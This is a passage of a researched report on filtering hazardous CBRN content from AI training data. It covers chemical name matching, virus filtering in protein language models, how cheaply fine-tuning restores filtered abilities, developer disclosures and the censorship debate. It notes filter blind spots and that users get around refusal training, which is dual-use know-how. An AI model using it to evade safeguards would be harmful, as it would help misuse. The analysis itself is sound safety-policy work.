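The experiments covered here provide almost no evidence about filtering content on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Chen and colleagues included radiological content in their definition of CBRN but could not use WMDP to measure the effect of filtering it. The NNSA classifier is poorly suited to this content because its indicators concern the development of nuclear weapons and treat nuclear medicine as harmless, whereas radiological hazards involve materials that hospitals and industry use every day. Much of the relevant text is about handling those materials safely, so removing it could make a model worse at giving safety advice.

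### Many names for one molecule

Chemistry has plenty of unclassified text, but a filter may not recognise which substance a text is about, even when it is ordinary alcohol (ethanol).

| In the text | Why matching is difficult |
|---|---|
| ethyl alcohol, grain alcohol | synonyms |
| EtOH | laboratory abbreviation |
| C₂H₆O | also the formula of dimethyl ether, a different substance |
| CCO, OCC, C(C)O | three spellings of the same structure in SMILES |
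| compound 4 | defined only within one paper |

SMILES notation represents a molecule as a line of text by following its bonds from atom to atom, so the same molecule can be written differently depending on the starting atom. Chemical software can convert these versions to a standard one before matching, but it can do little when a paper names a compound once and then refers to it by number, or shows a structure only in a drawing. Even with a complete list, entity matching therefore misses some documents and can undercount mentions in those it finds.

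The list can't be complete, because a new molecule may be toxic before anyone has named it. Campbell, Herington and White describe an earlier experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The researchers did not make the new molecules, so nobody knows whether the predictions were right.

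Chemical structures are also hard to label token by token. Campbell, Herington and White (2023) point out in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* that a group of atoms that makes one molecule toxic may be essential to a harmless one. Because the hazard depends on the whole molecule, a token filter that learned to mask particular groups would also mask parts of many harmless molecules.

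### Removing chemical data or adding noise

Campbell and colleagues wanted to let researchers share chemical datasets without helping anyone design toxic molecules. Their work predates the filtering experiments on language models and concerns much smaller models, which predict one property of a molecule from its description. They object to the simplest safeguard, omitting molecules whose measured property falls in a sensitive range, because a model can extrapolate beyond its training data.

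Suppose a property always equals 2x, and the dataset omits every molecule with x above 5. A straight line fitted to the remaining data still correctly predicts 20 at x = 10, because those data follow the same rule, so the omission protects nothing. If the true relationship curved sharply above 5, the line's predictions there could be badly wrong.

Their alternative is to keep the sensitive molecules but add random noise to their data. The expected squared error of a model's prediction is

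error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one training sample to another. Noise in y mainly raises the variance. Noise in x also introduces bias, because it flattens the relationship the model learns. By the standard formula for a straight line, the slope shrinks by the factor

variance of x / (variance of x + variance of the noise).

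If the sensitive molecules have x between 6 and 10, and the noise varies as much as x does, a line fitted to these molecules has on average half the true slope. It predicts 18 instead of 20 at the top of the range and 14 instead of 12 at the bottom, so the most extreme molecules appear closer to average than they are.

Campbell and colleagues tested the idea on a cubic curve, on artificial data from a neural network, and on measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fat rather than water. Selective noise raised the error in the chosen range, and on the neural network's data, noise in x raised it more than omission did. But omission alone often made predictions unreliable enough. The main advantage of noise is that its strength can be adjusted. On the cubic curve, omission also made predictions less stable in the range they wanted to preserve.

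None of these tests used toxicity data. Chemists use toxicity predictions to avoid harming people, as Campbell and colleagues acknowledge, and deliberate errors in the data could make a dangerous molecule look safe. In the closest experiment with a language model, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their training data, but this did little to strengthen their filter.

Few measurements are available for filters on chemical text. Chen and colleagues targeted chemistry but report only one overall WMDP result, a fall of 2.9 points. If that score gives every biology and chemistry question equal weight, a fall of 3.8 points in biology and none in chemistry would produce the same figure, so readers can't tell from it whether the filter worked on chemistry.

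### Removing viruses by category

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters from the others. Public databases list the source organism of most sequences, and a taxonomy records how the organisms are related, so excluding viruses requires only a lookup.

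Two well-known models used filtered training data. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and RNA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the model's developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. EvolutionaryScale excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its protein model, ESM3-open. It found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that Evo 2 initially did poorly on the excluded viruses but that the effect of the exclusion could be partly reversed.

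Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of its weakness comes from the filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators, compares filtered and unfiltered models directly. The researchers used the design of ESM-2, an open protein model from Meta, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens from UniRef50, a database that keeps one representative of each group of similar proteins. They compared four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did.

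| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The widest filter also removed any protein that matched a viral protein in at least 30% of its letters over most of its length, so more than four fifths of what it removed was not viral. At 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

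Their first measure was loss on hidden letters in proteins kept out of training. For mutations, they compared the probabilities of the new and the original amino acid at one position:

score = log p(new) − log p(original).

A low score means the mutation is implausible under the model. The evaluation ranks mutations by this score and correlates the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows the change in correlation for viral proteins relative to an unfiltered model of the same size.

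| Parameters | Rise in loss, all viruses removed | Rise in loss, similar proteins removed too | Change in mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.259 means perplexity is about 30% higher. The filters barely affected the smallest model because it had learned little about viral proteins even without filtering. From the smallest model size to the largest, mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viruses removed. Removing all viruses thus eliminated nearly two thirds of the gain from scale. Rathi and Radford also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered text models widens with scale.

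Removing all viruses from the training data changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size and left mutation prediction on them about the same. A third test, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, gave a similar result. At 3 billion parameters, precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on non-viral ones.

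The effects are somewhat uncertain because Maiwald and colleagues trained one model per design and stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap on viral proteins was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have made filtering look more effective.

### What near-perfect labels can and cannot do

These labels are about as accurate as a filter's labels are likely to get, and they made the filter selective. The main errors of a text filter, such as mistaking a news story for a technical paper, rarely occur when every sequence comes with its source. But the widest filter was also selective, despite removing about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, so accurate labels can't fully explain the selectivity. A model may learn little about other proteins from viral ones. Some damage could also be hard to see in the average loss. The removed proteins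 made up about 4% of the non-viral data, and if the model's loss on that share of the test proteins rose by 0.1, the average would rise by only 0.004.

A sequence correctly labeled as viral is not necessarily dangerous. About 70% of the viral sequences came from viruses that infect bacteria or that the database had not classified. Even the narrowest filter selected viruses by family, so it also removed harmless relatives of viruses that infect humans. Maiwald and colleagues used a smaller category, based on government control lists, only in testing. They had to add several viruses to it by hand because the databases could not match them automatically or did not record a human host.

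The filter also had its largest effect on viruses other than those a biosecurity official would choose. In the largest model with all viruses removed from its training data, a single family accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss, among families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, so filtering could remove the most ability there. At 650 million parameters, loss rose by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting viruses outside the control lists, but by only 0.070 on those from listed pathogens. The unfiltered models already performed poorly on most listed pathogens, perhaps because ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins. A filter might have more effect on these viruses in a stronger model, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

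Removing all the proteins labelled as viral still left similar proteins in the data. Excluding those as well made almost no difference in the two smallest models, but in the largest it increased the effect on loss by half, from 0.173 to 0.259. Larger models apparently learn more about viral proteins from similar non-viral ones. A text model could likewise learn part of a hazardous subject from ordinary biology, and better labelling would not prevent this.

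The most important limit is that further training can reverse the filtering's effects. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on viral sequences, average loss and average mutation prediction returned to the unfiltered model's level at every size. Restoring the largest model cost $47 to $79 in rented processor time and used at most about 0.4% as much compute as its pretraining. The cost was about $15 at 650 million parameters and less than $2 at 150 million. Restoration slightly worsened performance on other proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

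Even ordinary use could weaken the filter's effect. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, closed 63% of the largest model's initial gap in viral mutation prediction. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

The compute needed for recovery rose with model size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger protein models. The trend is too irregular to predict at what size this would happen. Recovery took 9 to 16 times as much compute at 650 million parameters as at 150 million, but only 3 to 6 times as much at 3 billion as at 650 million, although both steps increased the model's size more than fourfold.

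Computing costs alone do not explain why the text filter of O'Brien and colleagues held up better, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the further training runs in that project would cost about $50. The availability of data may matter more. Suitable papers are hard to collect, as O'Brien and colleagues argued, while the removed protein sequences are public and already sorted. The labels that let a developer remove every virus in one search also let anyone else collect the same sequences. The cost estimate leaves out finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins but would understate the cost of restoring a text model.

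AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why releasing a model's parameters is acceptable. For protein models, this study gives that argument little support, although it tested ability with viral proteins and not the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to train them. Their results with narrower filters give some support for controlling data, because in models with 650 million parameters these filters mainly affected the virus families they removed. The models did not readily learn about one family from the others, so withholding new sequences from a few families could limit what a model learns about them, but it would do little for families whose sequences are already public.

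## What AI developers disclose about their own filters

The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3 named the kinds of organism they left out of their training data. Developers of general language models can be much less specific. OpenAI says it filters CBRN text but doesn't explain what counts as CBRN text or how much of it the filter removes.

### OpenAI's reused filter

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes those filters in one sentence, which says that OpenAI used its Moderation API, a service that scores text for harmful content, and "safety classifiers"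 to remove several kinds of material, including CBRN content.

A "safety classifier" could be almost any of the learned methods, from fastText to a prompted judge. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is more specific about an earlier OpenAI filter for erotic text. OpenAI combined classifiers trained in-house with a word list and removed the documents they flagged as very likely to be erotic.

A filter may perform differently when it is reused on a new corpus. GPT-4o's pretraining data ran to October 2023, while the gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and were trained on text with a focus on science, technology and code. The same threshold could therefore remove a larger share of the newer corpus. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adjusted or retested the filters.

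OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss-120b could help with biological weapons by training a copy as a well-funded attacker might, to comply with dangerous requests, browse the web and use expert data relevant to biological risk. This copy stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability. It did well on written questions about biology, but on a test of correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, every model OpenAI tested scored below 36.4%, the threshold for the top fifth of human experts.

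These results don't show whether the filter worked. OpenAI reports no comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss, so the weak results could come from the model's size or its limited practical reasoning. In the strong results, web browsing and the expert data could have supplied knowledge that the filter had removed. A comparison between two smaller models, like those in the Deep Ignorance project, would have taken about 31,000 hours on H100 processors, or 1.5% of the 2.1 million hours it took to train gpt-oss-120b.

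There is a little evidence about whether the filter also removed harmless knowledge. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3, a stronger OpenAI model, on a test of health conversations, so the filter can't have ruined its medical knowledge. It could still have removed a good deal of specialised virology.

OpenAI describes filtering as an additional layer of defence and says most of its effective safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. That is a reasonable argument for other safeguards, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI describes its filtering so briefly.

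### Beam's two kinds of filter

Reflection AI, a US developer of open-weight models, describes its text selection in far more detail. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a model that has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The pretraining data came to 23.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

Reflection says its safety filter removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or other "not safe for work" content. It removed duplicates partly to make the model less likely to memorise passages. Reflection describes no filter for weapons knowledge in Beam, but says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. It does not report how much the safety filter removed or its error rates.

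Reflection's account of its text-quality filters shows how much detail a company can publish. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It also reports how many tokens remained in each subject after each later stage. In science and engineering, for example, a quality classifier reduced the web text from 3.38 trillion to 2.29 trillion tokens.

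Like the Marin project, Reflection AI compared classifiers. A large language model labelled several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and Reflection trained fastText and a small in-house classifier on those labels. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one. On ordinary web pages, fastText reached 0.850 and the in-house classifier 0.949, so fastText put about 15% of pairs in the wrong order and the in-house classifier about 5%. An older fastText classifier from the DataComp-LM project, trained on different examples, reached only 0.595. Here too, the training examples mattered more than the architecture, though both helped. Reflection then trained models on text ranked by different classifiers, and the classifiers ranked in the same order.

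Selecting for quality could make a CBRN filter more necessary. Reflection found that a widely used set of rules for cleaning web text would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens in its mathematics, code and science collections, so it wrote separate rules for each subject. Those rules presumably kept any hazardous papers in the collections. Reflection also tested its quality classifiers on well-written pages about taboo subjects, which a good classifier should not reject for their subject alone. The model was trained on its scientific text about twice on average, so a hazardous paper that scores well may be used more than once.

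Compute was probably not the obstacle to a CBRN filter. A classifier the size of ModernBERT would need to score each of Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens once. Using the earlier estimate, but counting only the parameters active for each token, this would take

(2 × 0.4 billion × 13.7 trillion) / (6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion) ≈ 0.3%

of the training compute. Preparing good labels, and deciding what to remove, would have taken more effort.

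Reflection's test results for its model Beam are consistent with having no biology filter. Beam got 52% of the written questions right on a test of practical virology, while human experts got 21.1%. Each question requires picking exactly the right set from at least four statements, so random guessing would score about 6% or less. Beam tied for third among 13 open models on virology but came eighth on general molecular biology. A filter aimed at hazardous biology should make a model rank lower on virology than on general molecular biology. This evidence is weak because the virology test has only 107 questions, giving a standard error of nearly five points, and many of the models scored close together.

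Reflection nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds no material risk compared with similar open models. OpenAI similarly noted that existing open models came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These comparisons help show what a release changes, but they give developers little reason to filter. If other open models already have the knowledge, a new unfiltered model passes, and the next developer can then compare its own model with that one.

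### What the disclosures leave out

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another open-weight family, says that the company filtered its training data to remove certain personal information and "other sensitive data", to protect privacy. Its description of training safeguards does not mention CBRN content, although the company's safety policies forbid instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm.

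The table summarises what each developer states where it describes its data filtering, with the Deep Ignorance project for comparison.

| Developer and model | Content removed | Method | Amount removed | Test of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | erotic text | in-house classifiers and a word list | not stated | not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | CBRN and other harmful content | Moderation API and "safety classifiers" | not stated | not stated |
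| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | CBRN, especially biology | GPT-4o's filters | not stated | not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 (2026) | personal and "other sensitive" data | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Reflection AI, Beam (2026) | duplicates, personal data, sexual content | "automated filtering" | not stated | not stated |
| Deep Ignorance, Strong Filter (2025) | hazardous biology | keyword list | 8.42% of web documents, 9.36% of annealing documents | comparison with an unfiltered model |

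O'Brien and colleagues also released the unfiltered model and versions of their models saved before annealing, so anyone can run new tests on them without relying on the published scores.

In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, a Fortune article by Goldman (2025), Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, complains about this lack of detail. EleutherAI took part in the Deep Ignorance project. She said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". Anthropic published its comparison of classifiers the same month, with a threshold and test results, but that comparison was an experiment and didn't describe the filter used for a released model. Her complaint still applies to the released models in the table. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) uses the term "blackbox filtering"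 for filtering whose criteria or methods developers don't disclose. Its examples include filters based on Meta's safety standards and Google's policies.

Biderman gave two reasons for the secrecy, competition and the risk of copyright claims. The copyright risk is a good reason not to publish the removed documents, since that would show what the company had collected, but a percentage doesn't identify any document. Competitors could learn from a detailed account of a filter, such as where the text came from and how the company selects it. But Reflection published token counts for every stage of its quality filtering without disclosing its suppliers or the design of its classifier, so a company can disclose a lot without revealing those details. Biderman also objected to the claim that these datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them, and Reflection's figures support her objection.

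Developers may also withhold details for security reasons. A complete blocklist could show readers what experts consider dangerous, and someone who knew a filter's blind spots could publish hazardous text in a form that it would miss. These are good reasons to withhold the blocklist and the flagged documents, which Deep Ignorance also withheld, but much weaker reasons to withhold the general definition of hazardous text or the share of text removed. Whether to publish error rates is harder to decide, because an attacker who saw low recall for one language would know to use that language.

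Without this information, a developer's statement that it filters CBRN content could accurately describe very different filters. One might remove 0.01% of a corpus by matching a few names, while another might remove 5%, including most of virology. A biosecurity official would worry that the first leaves in dangerous material, while a virologist would worry about how much of the field the second removes.

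A developer could also show sensitive details to outside reviewers without publishing them. OpenAI did this for its attack simulation, giving non-public information about the training data and methods to METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and to the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The same reviewers could examine a pretraining filter under the same conditions, starting with random samples of the documents it removed and those it kept.

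### Sharing one filter

Many developers could use the same filter instead of each building one in secret. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries called for this in a research agenda that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, listing shared filters for weapons-related text among the priorities for biological and chemical security. The contributors came from AI companies, government institutes, universities and campaign groups. They argued that such filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having bioweapon protocols in its corpus. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, was one of the agenda's lead writers, so its support for filtering is not fully independent of that project.

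Developers have a strong economic reason to build a filter together. Most of the compute for the Deep Ignorance filter went into preparing the classifier, which a group would have to do only once. The group could also split the cost of expert labels and examples in many languages, which a small company would struggle to obtain alone. Companies like Reflection, which plans filters for individual harms but has not yet described any, would gain the most.

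AI developers lose nothing by removing a protocol for making a weapon, but they may lose something by using the filters tested so far, which also remove ordinary biology and medicine. A company that sells a model to hospitals or drug developers has a reason to want that text, and might reject a shared filter that a more cautious company would accept. Developers could instead share the classifier's scores and let each company set its own threshold, but the company with the most to gain from biology text could then set the loosest one.

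Sharing a filter also spreads its mistakes. If every developer uses the same classifier, a hazardous paper that it misses ends up in every corpus, whereas separate filters would probably miss somewhat different papers. A good classifier for hazardous text is also good for finding such text, so its owners might have to restrict who can download the classifier. They could instead run it as a service, but developers would have to send it their training data, which they are reluctant to show anyone.

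### The censorship objection

A filter's design doesn't limit it to weapons content. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make AI models safer through pretraining filters, safety training or the screening of a chatbot's answers are also building better tools for censorship. Each method suppresses whatever its operator chooses, so every improvement also helps an operator who wants to suppress political opinions or historical events. To avoid disputes over where free speech should end, they count suppression as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users.

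As evidence that this already happens, they cite a 2024 Financial Times report on how Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile keywords for content that conflicts with "core socialist values". They also cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the text available in that language already reflects government control. This censorship affects the model through its training data, even if its developer never intended it.

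The best reply is that censors don't need this research. Keyword filtering is a simple method, and the Financial Times report appeared a year before the filtering experiments at Anthropic and in the Deep Ignorance project. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can also ban foreign models, as China has. They judge pretraining filtering the hardest of the methods to misuse, because it takes access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power. Changing a chatbot's hidden instructions takes almost no computing power. Filtering may also be poorly suited to suppressing opinions, if Deep Ignorance is right that it works on exact facts and not on general tendencies. Even if a filter removed every criticism of one government, a model could still learn how to criticise a government from ordinary political text.

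Newer methods could help a censor who wants to erase a particular event more than this reply suggests. Users can often get around hidden instructions and refusal training, and Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that such workarounds are insurance for freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet blocks. A pretraining filter removes that insurance, so the durability that makes it attractive for filtering weapons knowledge would also appeal to a censor.

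A user could still supply the missing history by putting an article about it in the prompt, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions from a supplied abstract. But someone who has never heard of a massacre won't think to look for an article about it, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon knows roughly what information is missing. Filtering could therefore censor the general public more effectively than it stops a determined attacker.

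Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, because models without safeguards also cause serious harm. They call for developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and for competition between models so that users have alternatives. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this requirement.

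Their objection is a weak reason to leave weapons protocols in a corpus, since developers can remove them without removing anyone's political views, but it is a much stronger reason to disclose what a filter removes. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently confirm that its CBRN filters removed only CBRN content. A developer could remove reporting on chemical attacks or nuclear accidents by mistake, for example by filtering on names, and users would have no way to find out why the model had so little information about these events. If developers shared a filter, every model trained with it would have the same gap, which would undermine the competition that Ball and Hackemann rely on.

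Disclosure rules would do little when a government itself orders the censorship. For these cases, Ball and Hackemann propose standard tests of what a model suppresses, which outsiders can run without the developer's help. Existing tests mostly cover a single country or a narrow subject. Asking models from several countries about the same events, in several languages, could reveal gaps that no single model would show, but only for events the test's designers already know about.
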